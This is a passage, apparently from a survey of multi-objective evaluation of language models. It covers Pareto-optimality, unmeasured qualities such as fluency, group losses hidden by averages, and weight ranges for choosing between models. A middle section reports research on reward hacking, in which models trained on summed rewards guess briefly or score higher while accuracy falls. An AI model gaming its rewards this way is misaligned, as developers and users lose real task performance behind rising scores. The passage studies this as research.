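A model that is weakly Pareto-optimal on two objectives stays so when a third is added, because any policy strictly better on all three would also be strictly better on the first two. Adding an objective also never increases a model's Pareto suboptimality gap. But a model that is Pareto-optimal on helpfulness and harmlessness can stop being so when honesty is added, if another model matches it on the first two and is more honest. Leaving out an objective can therefore lead a developer to reject a good model, or to keep one that could improve on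 the missing quality without getting worse on the others.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes this neglect of unmeasured qualities from the exploitation of a reward model's errors. A better reward model for helpfulness would reduce the exploitation but would not improve a quality that no reward measures. Fluency is one such quality. Developers tend to take it for granted, and a frontier of helpfulness and harmlessness scores doesn't show when it is lost. Gu and colleagues found that the language broke down in over 30% of responses from every method they compared except MODPO and their own.

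Other qualities are valuable only in combination. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. When trained on the sum of the two rewards, the model wrote about nine tokens per problem and solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 63% when trained on correctness alone. A model that always guesses briefly is at least weakly Pareto-optimal on these rewards, because no model can score higher on brevity. Li and colleagues conclude that Pareto-optimality among the rewards is not sufficient. When they rewarded brevity only for correct answers, the model solved 58% of problems, and its responses were 44% shorter than when trained on correctness alone.

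In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the sum of the rewards for accuracy, format and length rose from 1.445 to 1.973 within five training steps, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. A model trained with a rival method, which gives more weight to low-scoring rewards, had the best format and length scores in the comparison, so no other model dominated it. Yet it solved 43.5% of the test problems on average, down from 55.9% before this training.

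### Losses hidden by averages

Each objective is an average over prompts, so a gain for many users can hide a loss for a few. Suppose a developer replaces an old model with a new one, and 90% of prompts come from one group of users:

| | Old: helpful, harmless | New: helpful, harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Large group (90%) | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.65 |
| Small group (10%) | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.40 |
| Average | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.625 |

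The new model dominates the old one on average, but it is much worse for the small group on both qualities. If we counted each group's scores as separate objectives, there would be four, and neither model would dominate. The groups could also be topics, such as everyday questions and medical ones.

A model that is Pareto-optimal on the averages is also Pareto-optimal on the four separate objectives, because any policy that dominated it group by group would also have better averages. The converse is false. The old model may be Pareto-optimal on the separate objectives and dominated on the averages only because the averages weight each group by its size.

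If a user's group can be inferred from the prompt, a single policy could answer the large group as the new model does and the small group as the old one does. Its average scores would be (0.69, 0.645), which dominate the new model's, so the small group's loss would also be a sign that the new model is not optimal on average. A single policy can't do this when both groups send the same prompts and disagree about what a good answer is. Pooling the ratings then hides the disagreement, and evaluators can detect it only by looking at each group's ratings separately.

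### Which frontier point to choose

A Pareto-optimal model may still be a bad choice, even if the rewards are accurate and the list of objectives is complete. If the possible responses to a risky question are a full answer, A = (1, 0), and a refusal, B = (0, 1), then a model that always answers fully and a model that always refuses are both Pareto-optimal. Moving from one frontier point to another makes at least one objective worse, so dominance can't be used to decide which is better.

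Choosing between models requires a judgement about how much of one quality to give up for another, but that judgement need not be exact. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) starts from strict Pareto comparison, which leaves many pairs undecided, and adds a declared range of acceptable weights. One model then beats another if its weighted sum is higher at every weight in the range. Suppose a developer accepts any weight between 40% and 60% on helpfulness, with the rest on harmlessness. A model that scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness beats one at (0.5, 0.5) throughout that range, although it doesn't Pareto-dominate it because its harmlessness score is lower. Against a model at (0.6, 0.55), it loses at 40% and wins at 60%, so that pair stays undecided.

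Narrowing the range of weights lets a developer decide more pairs but increases the risk of picking a model that people like less. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* measures this risk on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared responses on four criteria and also gave an overall verdict. Of 30,425 comparisons, 26,843 had an overall winner. A developer can use such data to check whether a proposed range of weights agrees with people's overall verdicts.
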